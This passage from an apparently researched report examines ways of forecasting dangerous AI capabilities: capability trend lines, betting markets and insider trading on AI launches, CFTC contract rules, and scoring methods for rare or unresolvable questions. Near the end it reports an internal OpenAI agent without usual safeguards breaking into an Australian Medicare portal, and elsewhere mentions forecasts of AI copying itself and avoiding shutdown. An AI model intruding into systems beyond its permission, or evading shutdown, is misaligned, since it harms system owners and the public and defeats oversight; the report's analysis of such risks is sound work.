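| *AI 2027*, coding test | 85% by the end of August 2025 | about 75% that month |
| *AI 2027*, accelerating curve, 80% success | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| Median expert on the LEAP panel, 80% success | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

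The four-month line was very close to the outcome of 289 minutes, although that figure has a range from under two hours to 21 hours. The seven-month line would have reached that level about seven and a half months late. The panel did much worse on the virology test, but that test was new, so there was no past trend to extend. Trend lines can compete with other forecasting methods only when there is a history of scores, and a new kind of danger may not have one.

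Steeper curves were less accurate. In August 2025, commenters replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, checked *AI 2027* against GPT-5. The model's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and one commenter did not expect any model to reach eight times that by the end of the year. His intuition was more accurate for 2025 than the accelerating curve. By May 2026, though, an early Mythos model had reached 7.4 times GPT-5's figure. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also from August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by then, but the best model's horizon was just over two hours.

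The LEAP panel's forecast is less independent of the trend lines than it looks. Starting from 1.5 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.3 hours after eight months, almost exactly the median expert's forecast, while the faster line gives 6 hours. The panel may have been extending the slower line, knowingly or not.

Evidence from a handful of linked cases favours a plain exponential over unaided judgment for forecasting measured scores a year or so ahead. Forecasters still need judgment to choose between the four-month line and the seven-month one. The long METR line and the reconstructed index line both predicted dates that were too late, by about seven months and almost two years respectively. That is the worse error for anyone who needs lead time, so a sensible planner would prepare for the date on the fastest line that recent data support and not count on the slower one.

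## Betting markets on AI companies and their models

An exchange can list a contract on any event with a clear outcome, while a trend line requires a history of scores. So traders could in principle put a price on a danger that no test has yet measured, but most of the betting on AI concerns products and rankings.

### What people bet on

Polymarket and Kalshi list two main kinds of AI contract. One pays if a company releases a named product by a stated date, the other if a particular company or model tops a public ranking. On 2 November 2026, traders gave a version of Google's Gemini 4 an 80% chance of being the top model at the end of that month, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction market odds*. They gave Google a 56% chance of having the best model at the end of December, so they evidently thought a rival could take the lead within weeks.

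The ranking contracts have usually depended on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its scores work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, the expected share of votes for the leader is:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point lead corresponds to 51.4% of the votes, so a contract can pay out in full on a difference few users would notice. The voters also judge everyday answers, which are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

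AI contracts make up a small share of prediction-market trading. The Wall Street Journal reported that trading in them reached about $20 million in August 2025. Fifty times that amount would still be under 1% of the $120.7 billion that DeFi Rate reports for trading on all subjects in October 2026. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

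The real-money contracts most closely related to AI danger have been bets on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence and whether Congress will pass an AI safety law. Both outcomes depend on an institution's decision, so a company could have a dangerous model for months without either happening.

### Manifold and Metaculus

Two other sites, Manifold and Metaculus, take questions that a real-money exchange would avoid. Manifold is a market with play money and an automated market maker. Almost anyone can write a question there, and whoever wrote it usually decides how it resolves. Metaculus is a prediction poll that rewards people with points and a public track record. It combines their forecasts and gives more weight to recent ones.

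Metaculus and Manifold cover AI risks in much more detail than the exchanges do because it is so easy to open a question on them. Metaculus has asked whether AI would be the cause if a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity this century. Manifold users have traded on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, although nobody could collect on a correct bet that it will.

Play money doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. But football fans study the game anyway, whereas forecasters may need to be paid to spend a week reading technical reports on an obscure AI question. On the other hand, play-money sites are less tempting to insiders, since an employee with a secret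 has little to gain from betting there.

### Accuracy on AI questions

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), by two Metaculus staff members, responded to critics who had called the site's AI forecasts barely better than chance. It reported a Brier score of 0.207 on the site's yes-or-no AI questions. Always saying 50% would get a worse score of 0.25, so the forecasts contained some information.

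How much information the forecasts contained depends on the base rate, the share of questions that resolved yes. If that share was 30%, someone who always said 30% would have scored 0.21, almost the same as Metaculus. If it was 25%, someone who always said 25% would have scored 0.19 and beaten Metaculus. Forecasters can't know the base rate exactly beforehand, but Metaculus beat a coin toss by only 0.043, which is not much to rely on. The questions also predate the current generation of AI models.

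Metaculus forecasts move quickly when news arrives. In the spring of 2022, after several impressive models came out, the site's median date for a weak form of general AI moved about ten years earlier within weeks. That speed is useful in a warning system, but it also means that anyone who had planned around the previous date was relying on a forecast that a few product announcements could overturn.

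Real-money markets have a better record on some economic questions. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a study by Diercks, Katz and Wright, in which the outcome Kalshi's market rated most likely on the day before each Federal Reserve rate decision since 2022 was always correct. But AI companies don't keep to a schedule or give hints as reliably as central bankers do, so this record is weak evidence of how well the same exchanges would forecast a new model's abilities.

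Bond and share prices also reflect investors' expectations about AI, with far more money at stake than in betting markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether it turns out well or badly, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die. In the simplest version of the theory, raising expected annual growth from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points to the interest rate, and a 5% annual risk of extinction adds about five. Rates were far too low to fit such expectations, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term yields fell on average after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. That could mean investors expected less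 growth or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. Inflation, government debt and central banks also move interest rates, and a rise would not show whether investors expected a boom or a disaster. Share prices are no better as a warning because they track expected profits, and a model that can find software flaws may be both dangerous and profitable.

### Bets before the launches

The clearest evidence that AI contracts can reveal secrets is suspected insider trading. Polymarket's accounts are digital wallets with no names attached, but every trade is public. The data company Unusual Whales searched these records for accounts that were new, had little trading history and made unusually large bets on OpenAI. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets since March 2023 as suspicious, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

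The flagged bets concerned the release dates of Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and Sam Altman's position as the company's chief executive. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, a new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again. The largest cluster appeared in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome.

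More cases followed in the next two months. An account called AlphaRaccoon made over $150,000 in November by correctly predicting when Google would release Gemini 3. On 3 December it deposited $3 million and bet on 23 outcomes in Google's annual list of popular searches. Dubach reports that it got 22 right and made $1.15 million in under a day. One of its bets was that the singer d4vd would be the year's most-searched person, when market prices implied almost no chance of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and The Information reported that four accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that the company would release a new model by the 13th.

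This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove insider trading. The 13 wallets could belong to one person, or to people copying one another, and product launches often leave public clues. People who search for suspicious trades after the event are also more likely to notice new accounts that won than new accounts that lost. Dubach reports that about 85% of the trades flagged by Polysights, a service that looks for possible insider trades, were winners. That would be striking if the contracts cost 50 cents on average, but unremarkable if they cost 85 cents.

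In early 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, Wired reported at the end of February. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 77 positions were involved.

In May, US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer. Prosecutors say he ran the AlphaRaccoon account on Polymarket and used unpublished search data to make more than $1.2 million, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). He asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. He says he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

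### Insiders improve prices and drive others away

Some people in the industry have welcomed informed bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If a market is meant to produce accurate probabilities, a trader who knows the launch date is especially useful to it.

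Somebody has to take the other side of each bet. Suppose a professional dealer offers to buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a model launches, and public information puts the chance of a launch at 50%. Suppose also that 10% of traders know the answer and the rest buy or sell at random. If the launch is going ahead, 55% of orders will be to buy, because all the insiders and half of everyone else will be buying. If it isn't, 45% of orders will be to buy. A buy order therefore raises the dealer's estimate of the chance of a launch to 55%, and the dealer has to charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money on average. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay a seller no more than 45 cents.

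If half of the traders are insiders, those prices become 75 and 25 cents, and a single purchase moves the probability from 50% to 75%. But an ordinary trader who has done some research and believes the chance is 60% would buy at 55 cents, not at 75. When enough traders like her leave, the insiders have nobody to win money from, and the market loses what the rest of the public knew. Dubach quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz as saying that prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function".

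Timing is a more serious problem for early warning. Even someone who immediately spotted the 13 wallets and understood what their bets meant would have had at most 40 hours' notice of the browser launch, and most safeguards take months. Insiders have good reasons to wait before betting, because a launch date can slip, an early bet ties up money for longer, and a price jump weeks ahead may prompt an investigation. An employee who knew about a dangerous capability would have the same incentives.

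The information was also about products, and nothing in the flagged trades suggests that anyone bet on what a model could do to a computer network or a virus. Such a bet would require a suitable contract with enough money in it to justify the risk. An OpenAI engineer who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year would be foolish to risk her job for a few thousand, although the $16,000 bet on Altman suggests that some people may take such a risk.

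### Enforcement and company bans

Company bans now make that choice harder. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. The Information reports that more companies are extending their share-trading rules to cover these markets.

Exchanges have started to punish insiders too. Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years, after he traded about $4,000 on contracts tied to the videos. His employer then fired him, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Kalshi has also begun asking traders in some sensitive markets who employs them. In August, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) described a similar change at Polymarket, which had once encouraged informed trading.

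The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, treats contracts on events as derivatives. Its Rule 180.1 forbids people to trade on confidential information if doing so breaches a duty to the information's owner. An employee who bets on her company's unreleased model probably breaks this rule, but a stranger who overhears her in a restaurant and places the same bet probably doesn't, because he owes the company no duty.

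Courts are still deciding how far this law reaches. Besides Spagnuolo, prosecutors have charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier who took part in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, with betting on the capture. He allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that he, like Spagnuolo, wants his case dismissed. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. This should make insiders easier to find, but it will probably also make them more cautious, so prices may reflect less inside information from companies.

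### What US exchanges may list

Separate rules limit bets on harm. A 2010 law lets the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The commission's 2011 rule banned these categories outright. In 2024 the commission proposed to reaffirm that ban, but new leaders withdrew the proposal in February 2026.

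On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a replacement rule under which it judges each contract separately. It still expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war "in the overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). If the commission starts a review and issues no order within 90 days, the contract can stay listed unless the exchange has agreed to an extension. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

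*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that under the final rule, a contract "involves" one of the listed activities only if an event within that activity determines the payout. Under the commission's June proposal (CFTC, 2026), for example, a bet that a fraudster will commit a crime involves illegal activity, but a bet that a court will convict him does not, because a conviction is a lawful act. The table applies the proposal's reasoning to AI. The first row is the commission's own example, and the rest are inferences.

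| A contract pays if ... | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a politically motivated cyberattack cuts New York's electricity transmission for over a day | Blocked | Counts as terrorism |
| an AI agent illegally breaks into a named company | Blocked | A specific crime |
| an epidemic of any origin kills 100,000 people in 2028 | Blocked | Terrorism could cause it |
| US losses from cybercrime pass a set total in 2027 | Allowed | Resembles a general crime rate |
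| a company announces that its model has crossed a capability threshold | Allowed | A lawful announcement |

The exchange could keep the epidemic contract by excluding deliberate attacks, but that would remove the risk that a government worried about AI-assisted bioweapons wants to forecast. The cybercrime contract would measure harm only after it had happened. The announcement contract is the most useful of the five as an early warning and seems to be legal, but the company controls the outcome. A firm might delay the announcement or define the threshold generously, and the employees who know the test results would be barred from trading.

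The CFTC recognises this difficulty for the activities on its list. It argues in its proposal that prices carry little information when the only people with real insight can't legally trade, and that anyone who learns of a planned attack should tell the authorities instead of betting on it. The second argument applies well to dangerous capabilities. An engineer who reports a worrying test result to a regulator can explain what the model did and how to check it, whereas officials would see only a higher price if she bought contracts instead.

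Banning a contract doesn't necessarily stop the betting, which may move to less regulated foreign exchanges. The commission counts that risk as a reason to allow a contract. The Maduro bets took place on a platform the commission did not regulate.

### The Policy Analysis Market

Governments have considered using such markets for security warnings. In 2003 DARPA was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on political stability, military activity and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. Hanson, who invented the automated market maker, helped design it. The project's website also showed a few sample contracts on other subjects, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack.

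On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a way to gamble on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon resigned. No member of the public made a trade, so the market's accuracy remains unknown.

Hanson later replied that the market was meant to forecast broad trends, and that critics had mistaken a few background examples for its purpose. He argued that the stakes would have been too small to reward a terrorist, and that intelligence agencies already pay informants for information about violence. He also analysed the press coverage and found that better-informed articles tended to be more favourable to the project.

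The reply about small stakes was reasonable for the market he designed, but it doesn't apply to today's exchanges. Van Dyke allegedly won more than $400,000 betting on an operation in which he took part. In *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, Craig Holman of the consumer group Public Citizen warns that people may manipulate events to enrich themselves. A low betting limit would reduce that temptation, but it would also reduce the reward for honest research.

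The intelligence agencies' later classified market avoided much of the public's objection because its traders had security clearances and bet points rather than money. A similar market inside an AI company could let employees forecast dangerous capabilities without breaching confidentiality. Its organizers would then have to persuade decision-makers to use it, the same problem that limited the classified market.

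## Questions that resolve late, rarely or never

Officials are more likely to act on a forecast if the forecaster has a good record. For unlikely dangers, it can take hundreds of resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, but many of the questions that matter most will resolve decades from now or never.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose many unrelated events each have a true probability of 5%. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 1%. When an event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.99² − 0.95², or 0.0776. When it doesn't, her score is better by 0.05² − 0.01², or 0.0024. The gap between the two forecasters therefore has this average and standard deviation per question:

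average = 0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016

standard deviation = (0.0776 + 0.0024) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0174

The standard error of the average gap over n questions is 0.0174/√n, and the usual test counts a gap as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Setting 0.0016 equal to 1.96 × 0.0174/√n gives an n of roughly 460. Even with that many questions, a true gap of 0.0016 has only about an even chance of passing the test, because the measured gap varies by chance. An 80% chance requires about 930 questions.

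The logarithmic score needs fewer. It compares how probable each forecaster made the actual results. Every event multiplies the odds in favour of the 5% forecaster by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and every non-event multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. The average gain per question, in natural logarithms, is:

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln 0.96 = 0.041

A likelihood ratio of 20 means that the results were 20 times as probable under one set of forecasts as under the other. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so at 0.041 per question, reaching that ratio takes about 73 questions (3.0/0.041).

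Much of that reduction comes from a more lenient standard of proof, which assumes that one of the two forecasters is exactly right. With the 1.96 test, the logarithmic score would still need about 290 questions. A set of 73 questions would also contain fewer than four events on average. It would have about a 2% chance of containing none, in which case the results would favour the wrong forecaster by 20 to 1.

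Adding questions that will almost certainly resolve "no" adds little information. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated data with a fixed number of events and found that extra non-events made statistical tests no better at detecting a real relationship. Earthquake forecasters have the same difficulty with even rarer events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated up to 20,000 cases with a 0.1% chance each. It recommends checking, before looking at the results, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Anyone planning a tournament on AI risk could run the same check with little effort.

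In some cases the Brier score would rank the less useful forecaster higher, however much data was collected. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event whose true probability is 10%. A forecast of 0% scores better on average than a forecast of 25% because it is closer to the truth, yet it would never trigger a safeguard. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecaster would receive an infinite penalty the first time the event happened, and no later forecasts could offset it.

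All these figures depend on the questions being independent, which AI questions rarely are. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Three independent results would favour the experts by 17 to 1. These results probably share a cause, so the true ratio is closer to that for a single result, which is between 2 and 3.5 to 1.

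When questions come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the number required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ten questions depend on each new generation of models and the correlation is 0.3, the number required rises from 460 to about 1,700.

### Long contracts

A trader on a prediction market has to tie up her money until the contract pays. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within five years, and she can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract is worth 98 cents on average when it resolves. Money invested at 5% grows by a factor of 1.276 in five years, so buying "no" is worthwhile only below 0.98/1.276, or about 77 cents. The matching price of "yes" is 23 cents, so if enthusiasts push "yes" that high, a trader who knows the true probability is 2% still has no reason to bet against them.

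The table gives the highest "yes" price that could go uncorrected for the same 2% event. The row with 4% interest assumes the price stays steady.

| Time to resolution | Interest paid on the contract | Highest uncorrected price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 7 cents |
| 5 years | None | 23 cents |
| 10 years | None | 40 cents |
| 5 years | 4% | 7 cents |
| 5 years | 5% | 2 cents |

Paying interest on open positions helps because traders give up less by holding a contract. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Maresca (2026) reports in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that by early 2026 the rates were 3.25% on Kalshi and 4% on Polymarket. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader whose contracts halve in price earns half as much interest.

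The prices in the table are upper limits, and actual errors seem to be smaller. Maresca cites an analysis by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former exchange. Prices more than 100 days before resolution were wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, and traders overpriced unlikely events. Some of that error may instead arise because traders know less about distant events.

Maresca simulated 400 markets with AI agents as traders to separate the two causes. The agents had equally good information whether a market resolved in four days or in two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of error. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that agents put into the two-year markets from 17% to 62%. This is encouraging, but human traders may behave differently, and Maresca left out cautious agents because they rarely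 traded.

Paying traders interest doesn't correct the price of a contract on a catastrophe, because the contract pays out when money may be useless. Suppose a trader believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, but expects a dollar to be worth only ten cents to her afterwards. A "Yes" contract that pays a dollar is then worth one cent to her, before she allows for the wait. Worthless payouts therefore make catastrophes look too unlikely, but long waits tend to make unlikely events look too likely, and someone who sees a price of 5% can't tell which error is larger.

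Paid polls and panels have the same problem. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an adviser who estimates a firm's chance of going bankrupt and gets paid at the end of the quarter only if the firm survives. She does best by answering zero, whatever the true risk.

Rewards can also distort forecasts of *when* something will happen, even over fairly short periods. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that concern for reputation was enough to distort them strongly, even without payment. An organiser could avoid this by not scoring anyone, but would then have no way to tell who was accurate.

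### Proxy questions

A proxy question resolves soon and serves as evidence about one that resolves late or never. It is useful only if its answer would change the long-term forecast. For example, someone who thinks a catastrophe this century is 10% likely might give a proxy question a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to 30%, and a "no" would lower it to 5%.

Her expected Brier score on the catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09, if she never learns the proxy's answer. Learning it lowers the expected score to 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.08. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would lower it to zero, so the proxy provides about 11% of the improvement the oracle would.

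In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to look for good proxies. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%.

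One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. At least half of the people in each group had some question that was 5% to 10% as informative to them as an oracle. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many measures of its capabilities, were much less useful.

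A proxy question is likely to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers. These groups agreed about much of the future, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Few questions that resolve by 2030 could settle a disagreement like that. The institute had also chosen people for their opposed views, so proxy questions might narrow disagreement more on an ordinary panel.

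The 5% figure depends on people correctly predicting how much they will change their minds, but the two biosecurity surveys suggest they may overestimate this.

Proxies may be more useful for identifying bad forecasters, because an organiser can choose questions whose answers are uncertain. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 5% has the odds wrong by a factor of about five. If she makes the same error when the true probability is 50%, she will say 16%, and about 33 independent questions would reveal the error by the 1.96 test, compared with 460 when the true probability is 5%. This works only if people make similar errors on both kinds of question. The institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about AI in 2030 should count in favour of its forecasts for 2100.

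Planners can also use proxies without turning them into probabilities of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable events should prompt a rethink of a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take weeks or doing more than half of AI research.

### Scoring panels against each other

If nobody can wait for the outcome, an organiser can use reciprocal scoring, dividing forecasters with good records into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

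Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and vaccinations. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, which were told that their forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, scored against the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, or not scored. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations, relative to the average of the unscored group; lower is better.

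| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the truth for the middle forecasts. Across the whole range, including the values people thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, it gave about two-thirds of the benefit of scoring against the truth, a statistically significant difference. This matters for early warning because dangerous events are usually at the edge of the range.

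Lehmann points out that the participants had good reason to think superforecasters knew more than they did. Predicting what the superforecasters would say was therefore close to predicting the truth. Two evenly matched teams might behave differently.

Karger and colleagues tried two such teams in August 2020, with about a dozen strong forecasters in each. The teams predicted how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save, and their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths were too low. The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The CDC later counted just under 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

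The main objection to the method is that it rewards agreement whether or not the agreed answer is true. Suppose an organiser asks three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and pays them only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after weeks of modelling. Any of these answers is stable, because anyone who changes her answer alone loses the payment. Karger and colleagues reply that if everyone knows at least one person always works hard, the others have to work hard to match her. They also suggest keeping team members anonymous and having outside judges rate people's reasoning.

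Forecasters also have a reason to leave out what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two people for labelling a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a solution. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. Large teams therefore help with an obscure article, but not with a company's secret test result. If each person's chance of learning that result is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that nobody on the other team will know it, so a forecaster's best strategy is to ignore it.

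Most people in the COVID-19 trial seem to have been honest anyway. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and that their reports then typically differed from their beliefs by about 15%.

A related method did badly in an online game. Players paid for matching other people's reports quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while players paid a fixed fee were more truthful. The game was simple and had many rounds, which made collusion unusually easy, and honest answers took no effort. Lehmann also cites a more encouraging 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. But after reviewing more than 25 methods that don't need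 a known outcome, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend them for use in policy.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring more widely, for instance to find out which proxy questions other forecasters would consider informative. That could help organisers choose proxies, though it would again measure forecasters' opinions of a question's value.

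### Markets that settle on a later trader's report

A market can also pay people without waiting for the event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one in which traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. If the price was p before a trader arrived, she reported q and the last report was r, her payment is proportional to:

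r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a trader raises the price from 10% to 20%. If the last trader says 30%, she gains 0.13, and if he says 10%, she loses 0.04. The market might close within weeks, so she doesn't have to wait years for her money or rely on it still having value after a catastrophe.

A trader could try to mislead the last trader. Suppose the price is 50% and her evidence supports 49%, but the others know she might have found evidence that supports 99%. If she reports 99% and the next trader knows almost nothing, he will believe her and report about the same. She then profits if his report settles the market.

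To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues score a trader only if enough others, each with their own information, trade between that trader's report and the last one. The last few traders get a flat fee. An organiser who wants to score 40 people on average, with at least ten more after each of them, would give the market a 1/50 chance of closing after each report. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the random closing also keeps the last trader from knowing that his report will settle everyone's payments, but warns that the design would be tricky to run in a market open to anyone.

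The design answers the objection about agreement better than reciprocal scoring does. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the price and everyone earns nothing. Honest reporting is a stable strategy, but only if traders start from the same prior belief and have independent evidence. On AI risk, many forecasters read the same evaluations. The sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also remained far apart after weeks of discussion, so a trader's payment could depend mostly on which side the last trader was on. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late reports, which would reduce that problem.

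*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a simpler version with play money. If trading ends at 3%, for example, a random draw gives the market a 3% chance of settling as "yes". The paper argues that traders could easily come to share what they know in a chat and trade as if the true answer would settle the market. There is little evidence yet for either design, and Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step for theirs.

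### Paying for an answer

A sponsor can pay for a test to settle a question. The Active Site trial tested AI help in the laboratory, for example, and the SCORE programme tested scientific claims. The sponsor doesn't have to test every question. Lehmann notes that a scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that the organiser will check a forecast, because this reduces every expected reward by the same proportion.

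Suppose a sponsor asks for forecasts of ten dangerous capabilities, and each test costs $1.9 million, as METR estimated for the Active Site trial. Testing all ten would cost $19 million. The sponsor could instead collect all the forecasts, test one capability chosen at random, and offer ten times the prize for accuracy on that one. This would cut the testing cost to a tenth, and forecasters who care only about their average winnings would have the same incentive as if all ten were tested. The chance that the test could prove them all wrong would also discourage them from settling on a convenient shared answer.

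Random testing encourages honesty but builds a track record slowly. At one test a year, 73 results would take 73 years. Tests with many separate steps would provide more outcomes, although steps in the same trial are closely related.

An easier way to resolve a question is to appoint people to decide the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, suggests a "resolution council" for questions with no clear source of truth. One such question is how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computation is to spread unauthorised copies of itself. The list acknowledges that a council might know no more than the forecasters, who would then again be predicting a panel's opinion.

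A test provides independent evidence, but only about what it measures. It can show whether novices can grow a virus with an AI system's help, but not whether anyone will start an epidemic. The sponsor also needs access to the model, preferably before its release and with the safety filters off, which requires the company's cooperation.

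## Confidential test results and interested forecasters

AI companies run most of the tests that could settle a forecast about a dangerous capability, and they see the results first. They also use their newest models internally before anyone else can. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the lowest point on the loss curve Anthropic published in December 2026 belongs to a system it uses internally and has not released. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track how much of their own research is done by AI. But a company may not want to share the figures, for fear of helping rivals, attracting regulators or damaging its reputation.

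### How long outsiders waited

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and texts the government gave to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
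|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and it saw no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It emailed the agency at an address for public tip-offs, where nobody looked at the message for a day and a half. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that by 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly said OpenAI took too long. But for up to two-thirds of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI had not yet documented the breach.

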